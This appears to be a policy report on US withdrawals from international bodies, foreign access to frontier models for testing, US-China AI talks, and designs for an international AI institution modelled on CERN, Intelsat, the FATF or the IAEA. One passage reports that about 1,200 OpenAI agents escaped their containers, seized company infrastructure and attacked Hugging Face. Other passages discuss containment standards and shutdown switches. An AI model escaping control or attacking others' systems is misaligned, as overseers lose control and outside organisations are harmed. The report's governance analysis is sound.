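On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) accuses many of them of promoting "global governance" and programmes that conflict with American sovereignty.

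Most of these organisations cannot order a government to do anything (the IPCC, for example, only assesses research), but the sovereignty objection still applies to them, because their reports and standards influence courts, banks and regulators, and voters cannot remove the people who write them. The FATF's lists, for example, have led many countries to change their laws to satisfy a body in which they have no seat. The objection is much weaker when the state that leaves had a vote and a large share of the staff.

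The full list is in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). About a dozen of the organisations deal mainly with science or technology, depending on where one draws the line:

| Field | Organisations the United States was told to leave |
|---|---|
| Climate and nature | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES; Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research; International Union for Conservation of Nature |
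| Energy | International Renewable Energy Agency; International Solar Alliance; Renewable Energy Policy Network for the 21st Century |
| Other research and technical work | UN University; Science and Technology Center in Ukraine; Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories; Pan American Institute of Geography and History; Global Forum on Cyber Expertise |

In January 2025 Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO again, effective 31 December 2026. In *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, the department's spokesperson, Bruce (2025), cited Palestine's membership and a "globalist, ideological agenda" for development.

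UNESCO had tried to prevent the US withdrawal. Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, met Vice President Vance, Republican donors and Jewish organisations, and the American Jewish Committee wrote to the Secretary of State in UNESCO's favour, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Depending less on American money helped UNESCO more than lobbying did. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that the United States supplied only 8 per cent of UNESCO's overall budget by 2025. It also reports that China was the largest contributor to the regular budget by 2020 and has gained influence over UNESCO's work, including its standards for AI in education.

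The United States remains in some technical bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the IAEA and the World Meteorological Organization, which are not on the January list. American officials want to spend more effort on standard-setting bodies where they compete with China, including the ITU, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats*. Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, sees the withdrawals as an attempt to narrow what international bodies do. At an ITU conference in Baku, the United States had argued for narrow wording and against wider mandates. Washington might therefore accept a technical AI body with a short list of tasks even if it would reject a broad one. But the January memorandum left the review of memberships open, so more withdrawals may follow.

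### Washington's position on AI

In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointments to the UN's AI panel, partly on sovereignty grounds. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Trump has since said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. In September he told reporters he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

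His domestic policy has changed slightly. On 9 October 2026 his new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). These reports would give the government information it could share, though the requirement creates no international obligation.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced AI. He plans to make this the main subject of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of leading economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 is unlikely to produce binding rules while Trump is in office, because he opposes outside limits.

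### Who may see the models

An international body cannot judge advanced models without access to them. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. A similar restriction could therefore stop an international laboratory's staff from using an American model.

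Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that regularly tests models before release, so it had more reason than most to expect access. But Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States had received access. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, which cites Politico.

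A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the policy was either newer than the official implied or allowed exceptions. Some later reports also attribute the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 to the White House request. That seems doubtful unless there was an earlier private request, because Mythos 5.1 came out weeks before the one Politico described.

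The White House lifted the block in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who announced the change on the 12th. He gave some of the credit to King Charles III, whose recent summit had brought together ministers and technology executives. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

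He was right to be careful, because Britain lost access and then regained it without any change in the law. A treaty could give an international body a legal right to test models, but the United States would have to join it. Otherwise, American companies could not ignore a request or an export rule from their own government.

### Pressure to choose a side

The United States is also building its own AI groupings. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding framework for supply chains in AI, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined it. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity.

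By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning those 35 governments that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*. The draft did not name China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

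Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both camps. It has critical minerals that the United States wants, which gives it some room to resist American pressure. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and has not signed WAICO's agreement, but its long rivalry with China may be as good an explanation as any American pressure.

Such pressure did not keep Britain, Germany and France out of China's infrastructure bank. The United States has more to withhold this time, including chips and early access to models. But a threat to exclude a country works only if the country values what it would lose, and signatories to a non-binding framework may not have received much yet.

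### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through any international organisation. After a state visit by Xi Jinping in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two announcements are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", and the Chinese State Council uses "AI".

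In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences. A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

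Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the November 2024 understanding, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since a human can be "involved" by approving hundreds of targets that a machine has selected.

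Their next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump says that Xi plans to attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

These talks do not commit either country to joining an organisation. They could make one easier to found, as private American and Soviet talks did for IIASA. They could also make one seem unnecessary, because two governments that can warn each other directly have less need of a secretariat. Other countries would then be left out.

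### Objections from China and developing countries

China bases its case on what it calls digital sovereignty. It argued in a position paper of 23 July 2026 that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Chinese officials see American-led groupings as an attempt to hold China back and make other countries help. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Washington wanted to draw a "digital curtain" across the world market.

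The controls partly justify this complaint. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China would find it hard to accept common limits on AI while a future partner restricted its computing power. But Outlook Business notes that China has also used its critical minerals as leverage and has considered limiting foreign access to some of its advanced models. China could also cite digital sovereignty to refuse foreign inspectors, so its position on inspections is close to that of the United States.

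Developing countries object more to being left out. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. The seven G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. A country that had no part in writing a standard may still have to meet it to sell software abroad or buy chips.

The November chip rule, for example, requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil have signed the agreement of WAICO, China's organisation. Singapore and Thailand have not, but the rule still applies to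 them.

Some states also fear that early rules will make existing inequality permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967. India refused to sign, and after its test in 1974 the main suppliers formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 that group exempted India, which could then buy fuel and reactors without joining the treaty. An agreement that let only the countries now leading in AI train the most powerful systems would give other countries the same reason to refuse. Safety may require limits on who can train such systems, but excluded countries would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to the results.

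### Who would know if a member cheated?

A government that accepts everything so far can still have a good reason not to join, because a rival might cheat. If two rivals agree to limit their most advanced AI and one secretly breaks the agreement, the other loses its lead and may not find out until it is too late to recover. American officials can also argue that the risk is greater for the United States, because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would expose cheating there sooner than in China.

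The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the best historical support for this argument. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies. AI developers could make the same complaint about inspectors who wanted to see their models.

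China could answer that Washington is an unreliable partner too. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. After the latest US withdrawal from UNESCO, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman pointed out that it was the third and that the United States had long failed to pay its arrears. Leaving openly is different from cheating in secret, but both harm the other members.

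Supporters of an agreement can fairly reply that inspection has worked between enemies when there was something physical to count. Under a treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, but it did remove a whole class of missiles for decades. Large data centres are also physical and hard to hide. However, a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and better algorithms may let a developer do more with fewer chips.

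The other reply is that many useful tasks do not require a state to give up an advantage. A government loses little by sharing a warning about a dangerous model or contributing to a joint scientific assessment, even if its rival does not do the same. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing fits this description, but their understanding on military AI does not, because a state that let machines make decisions might act faster and gain an advantage in a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding. A human's role in a decision is also much harder for an inspector to observe than a missile.

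## Models proposed for an international body for advanced AI

Some proposals for an AI body would cost governments little more than a research budget, while others would require the United States to stop its companies from training their best models outside an international project. Many of the ideas date from 2023, when researchers began looking for existing organisations to copy.

### The four models of 2023

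*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest surveys of possible models. It lists eight jobs that might need international action, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and groups them into four possible organisations. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, so they were helping to design organisations that could oversee their own companies.

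| Organisation | Job | Precedents | Difficulties the authors expected | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research to assess; political interference | UN scientific panel on AI |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, FATF, the civil aviation agency ICAO | Persuading states to take part; keeping standards up to date | None |
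| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund | Possible misuse; lack of infrastructure and training | WAICO, so far mainly through China's own promises |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to models | CERN, ITER | Companies may withhold models; researchers may leave the leading laboratories | National AI safety institutes |

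Ho and colleagues left open whether these should be new organisations or additions to existing ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024 because the problems and the people involved were too varied. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil objects to a global AI agency for a similar reason and proposes that the UN update its existing institutions instead. This is a good argument against one agency for everything, but few current proposals are that broad.

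The UN panel now assesses the science, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, co-chairs it. The remaining proposals are for a joint laboratory, a commercial consortium, a standards body and a verification agency.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

People use the name "CERN for AI" for such different things that the American research institute RAND tried to sort them out. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and suggests judging them with Porter's five forces. Companies use this tool to work out how much pressure they would face from existing rivals, new rivals, substitutes, suppliers and customers.

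It is an odd tool for analysing a public laboratory, but it helps identify useful questions. CERN's largest accelerator has few rivals, and nobody sells a substitute. A laboratory that built advanced AI would compete with rich companies for researchers and buy its chips from the same few suppliers. Its users could also use a cheap open model instead. A laboratory that did only safety research would face less of this pressure.

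The safety laboratory is the most modest version. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says it would need its own data centres, secure funding and privileged access to companies' models and training data. It could produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little commercial reason to pay for. Supporters include the computer scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. If the laboratory followed CERN's rules, each member state would have one vote, and its status as an intergovernmental organisation would give it some protection from political pressure.

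The main objection is that such a laboratory would depend on companies for the systems it studied. Researchers might also learn more by working inside those companies. Chatham House replies that some research, such as working out what happens inside a model, may not need the latest systems. That is true, but many of the most worrying abilities appear first in the newest models, and Britain's institute lost access to some of these models for weeks in autumn 2026.

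Other versions would build advanced AI themselves. The most detailed European design is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed laboratory would look for ways to make general-purpose AI reliable and turn the best results into advanced systems. Programme directors with wide discretion would fund outside teams, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the more sensitive work.

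The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in tiers, with less access to sensitive technology. A board of members' representatives would keep final control. One expert board would check that the work still served the laboratory's mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing systems.

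The Centre recommends founding the laboratory as a "joint undertaking", a type of research partnership that Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows. To create one, the European Commission proposes a regulation and the EU's member governments adopt it, so no national parliament has to ratify a treaty. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has already called for a CERN for AI.

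Funding is a bigger problem than law. The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about eight times as much per year as all CERN's members pay together, but Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The EU had capped its computing investment in any single "AI factory", a centre that supports start-ups and researchers, at €400 million. This was enough for about 5,000 leading chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, whose founders pooled their resources under a binding treaty.

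The Centre answers that the richest developer will not necessarily win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just built a strong model with relatively few resources. This argument was reasonable in early 2025 but is less convincing now that the largest training runs have become much more expensive. It may still hold for research on reliability.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar partnership among what it calls "bridge powers". It argues that hospitals, banks and other demanding customers want AI they can control and rely on, and that countries with strong data protection and courts are well placed to supply it. Its precedents are CERN and Airbus. Airbus is the closer match because it had to compete for sales with established American companies. France and West Germany launched it around 1970,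 but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and a newcomer in AI will not have that long to catch up.

The most ambitious versions would end the competition. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another of the 2023 authors, suggests merging the leading developers' most advanced work into one highly secure and transparent project.

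In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would end the race between companies, but only if somebody could detect secret projects. A laboratory with a monopoly would therefore also need a verification agency, and whoever controlled the laboratory would have enormous power.

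An essay on the forum LessWrong, *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, argues that governments should found an IAEA for AI instead, because political agreement has to come before technical work. For example, governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer and then let experts tighten the detailed limits. The essay argues for a joint laboratory only if it comes with a pause and brings DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project. CERN's founders did much of their technical work before governments had ratified anything, so technical work can come first. But they were designing an accelerator, and governments did not have to stop companies from building one.

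### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wants governments to build AGI through a jointly owned business modelled on Intelsat, the American-led satellite organisation. He sets out the details, including a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He is tentative about the proposal, says many of its specifics are probably wrong and does not plan to continue the research.

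The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. He expects the process to begin with campaigning inside the United States, while a few other democracies form a coalition to bargain with Washington together.

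The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. This would be extremely expensive, since MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit for outside training at 10²⁷ operations, the basic arithmetical steps a computer performs during training. Anyone exceeding it would need the project's approval and have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not do much AI research by itself. The project could change the limit as the technology improved. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get cheap access to some of its models, a share of its profits and a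 promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did not respect it would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent without paying, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent and Iceland about 0.03 per cent. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

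Votes would follow shares, except that companies would have none. The American share of the votes therefore depends on which shares count:

| Shares that count | United States (%) | Eight other founders (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| All except 23 per cent sold to companies | 67.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Founders' shares only, before others join | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0 |

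The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If all shares counted, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough, so the United States would need every other founder or some votes from later members. In the other two cases it would have two thirds of the votes by itself, and only the six-founder rule would limit its control. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule, perhaps by mistake, and any government considering the plan should insist on it.

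Physical safeguards might matter more than votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. This would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, though less so once a model was running in an American data centre.

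The United States already leads in AI, so it is hard to see why it would agree to any of these proposals. MacAskill answers that agreeing would let it share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if it refused. He thinks the United States would be most willing if it expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, though he considers it more likely to take a more moderate view of AI.

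A recent agreement weakens the argument about chips. In November 2026 Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, four of the eight other founders he proposes, signed an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The United States got this cooperation without offering the four countries shares or votes in its AI projects.

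In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a less demanding alternative, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and investors anywhere could buy shares. The home government would set safety rules, strengthen the companies' governance and assure foreign investors that it would not confiscate their shares. Bostrom thinks this is more practical than a new CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because it builds on existing companies and laws.

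Shares would spread the profits more widely, but mostly to people and countries that already have money to invest. Shareholders might also have little control. Anyone can buy shares in Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, but its two founders hold about half the votes. Bostrom's model allows for additional international agreements, and foreign shareholders would at least give a company's home government some reason to hesitate before seizing it. MacAskill's plan would give poor countries more, since they would not have to pay for their shares, but it needs a treaty that the United States has shown no interest in signing.

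### A standards body with trade penalties

A standards body could leave AI development to companies and review how governments regulate them. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) developed an early version, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI met a common standard. Certified countries could refuse to import AI products made with parts from uncertified countries, or refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips. A country might have to apply both restrictions to be certified.

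Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin initiative, returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, with more alarming evidence. Trager (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their digital containers that spring, took over part of the company's infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, the largest online collection of AI models. But he sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because the United States and China each want to stay ahead.

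Trager's organisation would begin with a declaration by leaders or ministers, as the FATF, the task force against money laundering, did in 1989. Members would then agree standards and write them into their own laws. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, or require companies to accept outside safety tests. They might also require strict supervision, and a means of stopping the process, whenever AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement. The organisation could revise the standards quickly after an incident, as the FATF did when it adopted new standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

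Reviewers would read each country's laws and orders, certify the countries that met the standards and name those that did not. International inspectors would not visit companies, but the organisation could collect data from cloud-computing providers and, by agreement, from AI developers. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that complied. The Netherlands could withhold its machines for printing chips, Germany its optical equipment and South Korea its memory chips, while Japan and Taiwan could stop supplying materials.

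This list shows how much power middle-sized countries have over AI, but using that power against the United States would be risky. American companies supply essential parts and software for making chips, and the same countries rely on the United States for their defence. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if enough of their trading partners do. That is more plausible if the first standards are close to what both governments already require.

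Reading a country's laws is also easier than finding out whether it enforces them, and the FATF's reviewers try to do both. Data from cloud providers would help with checking enforcement, but the largest providers are American companies, and some of them develop advanced AI themselves.

Another advantage of the summit route is that the founders would not have to decide whether Taiwan is a state. The FATF's regional partner in Asia admits "jurisdictions", and Taiwan belongs to it as "Chinese Taipei".

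Trager thinks governments could set up such a body within months. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has a longer timetable. He wants to agree an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and will probably start with private talks, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites Politico. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

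In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most advanced models before they reached the US market, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. AI companies would pay for it, as brokerage firms pay for FINRA, the private organisation that regulates them in the United States. An American body would be quicker to found than an international one and easier for the US government to accept. Other countries would probably benefit from the tests, since most of the leading companies sell to Americans, but they would have no say in what the tests covered.

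### An IAEA for AI

The largest group of governments to support a new institution so far has formed around Norway and Finland. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release models, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

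The appeal had 22 signatories at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted 22 states, but two signatories were from Finland and one was von der Leyen. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed the agreement to create China's organisation, WAICO, two months earlier. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates later signed the American declaration on supply chains. The appeal therefore has support from countries in both the Chinese and American initiatives, but not from China or the United States. Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also absent at the launch. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal.

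Stubb would like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it is under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hopes the G7 and the G20 will take up the issue because they are more focused. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

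The founders have so far agreed on few details. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency and does not define the thresholds that would bring states together. This lack of detail made the appeal easy to sign, but it leaves open whether the institution would inspect companies itself or only help governments check one another.

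On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a narrower international body that would oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would at first keep such models disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents and eventually make it public. The scientists consider voluntary promises inadequate. A month earlier, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a White House accord that has no formal means of enforcement.

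Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of a threat to human existence. He may be right about the incidents, but containment standards and incident registers are meant to reduce engineering failures, whether or not those failures threaten human existence. Airlines report faults and near misses for the same purpose.

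Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites and that others could detect their tests, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial equipment already spread around the world. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, makes this argument in Fortune (2026) and recommends the FATF as a better model. The differences are real, though her career may have influenced her choice of model.

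It is also harder to define what inspectors of AI should look for. The IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, and that amount does not fall as engineers become more skilful. The obvious equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, but the 2023 survey cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million four years later. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so an agency would have to keep lowering its limit on computing and inspect more and more developers.

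More recently, Chatham House has judged enforceable agreements politically impossible for the United States and China at present. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. An agency could avoid part of the Chinese objection by counting chips and checking how much computing a data centre uses, without seeing the models. That would reveal large secret training runs, but not whether a declared model was safe.

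Supporters of the appeal have one answer to American and Chinese reluctance. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr (2026) suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU jointly bar companies that refuse safety testing and independent audits from operating in their markets. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common programme for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The restriction could work for products on sale, but it would do much less about a model that a company kept for its own research or supplied only to its government.

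### Do the precedents fit?

CERN built something that its members needed and no company sold. The same would be partly true of a safety laboratory, since its results would be useful to everyone and companies underfund the work. But CERN owned its accelerators, whereas a safety laboratory would have to study models owned by others. A laboratory that built advanced AI would own its models but, unlike CERN, it would have commercial rivals and its work would have obvious military uses. CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* adds that CERN's founders were mostly Western Europeans who shared a scientific discipline. New organisations would have to bring together many more cultures and resist capture by multinational companies.

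Intelsat's partners could bargain because the United States needed their ground stations. The best equivalent for an AI project is chip-making equipment, but it gives partners weaker protection because data centres keep working for years after a supplier stops sending new chips, while closing a ground station cut off calls immediately. The US government also has less reason to bring in foreign partners now. It founded Intelsat partly to act before AT&T could, but today it is content to let companies lead.

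The FATF is the most encouraging precedent for speed, because Trager's proposal could also start without a treaty. His other models, ICAO and its maritime counterpart, both needed treaties, and the maritime organisation's convention, adopted in 1948, did not enter into force until 1958. But the FATF's lists work largely because banks need access to dollars and fear American regulators. In AI, the United States would be both the country that made such penalties effective and one of the main countries under review. The FATF's founders could also start from established banking practices. An AI standards body would have much less to build on, although developers and national institutes now have some experience of testing models.

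The IAEA comparison is weakest on inspecting the strongest states, which is what matters most to its supporters. The agency's American founders had nuclear technology to offer and kept their own weapons plants closed to inspectors. Norway and Finland have no comparable technology to offer, and the systems they most want to check belong to the strongest states. The 1987 missile treaty is a closer precedent for that task, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors. They agreed to this after years of direct negotiation, without an international agency. Other governments cannot make such an agreement for the United States and China, but in the meantime they can prepare standards, train inspectors and develop ways of counting chips.

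## Which existing organisation could sponsor an AI body

In their appeal, Norway and Finland ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution, but they do not say who should start the work. The obvious candidates are the UN itself, UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the OECD, the IAEA and CERN.

Five tests help to compare possible sponsors. The sponsor should have both the United States and China as members, so that it can reach the governments that regulate nearly all the leading developers. It should be able to convene governments quickly, and AI experts have to trust it enough to work for it. It needs some early funding, though not necessarily much, since CERN's provisional council spent less than 3 per cent of the laboratory's first seven-year budget. It should also be willing to let the new body become independent, because a body that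 stays under its parent is exposed to the parent's disputes and budget cuts.

| Candidate | US and China members? | Convenes quickly? | Trusted by AI experts? | Early funding? | Lets the new body go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and Secretariat | Both, of 193 | Fairly | Partly, through its scientific panel | Very little | Only if states write a treaty |
| UNESCO | China only from 2027 | Yes | On ethics more than engineering | Very little | Yes |
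| ITU | Both, of 194 | Fairly | On technical standards | A little | Little record of it |
| OECD | US only, of about 40 | Yes, among rich countries | Fairly well | Some | Yes |
| IAEA | Both, of about 180 | Only on nuclear matters | On inspection, not on AI | Very little | Yes |
| CERN | Neither, of 25 | In Europe | On computing and open science | Only if others pay | Yes, when it acts as host |

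### The UN and its agencies

The General Assembly has the widest membership and has already started two AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. The Assembly can act by majority, as it did when it appointed the panel over American objections. But the United States would probably ignore a regulator that the UN founded in the same way.

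The UN Secretariat is short of money. Bodies that the General Assembly creates by resolution remain part of the UN, so a separate organisation would need a treaty conference like the one that adopted the IAEA's statute at UN headquarters in 1956. Secretary-General António Guterres supports the idea of a new institution, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so its supporters will have to persuade his successor.

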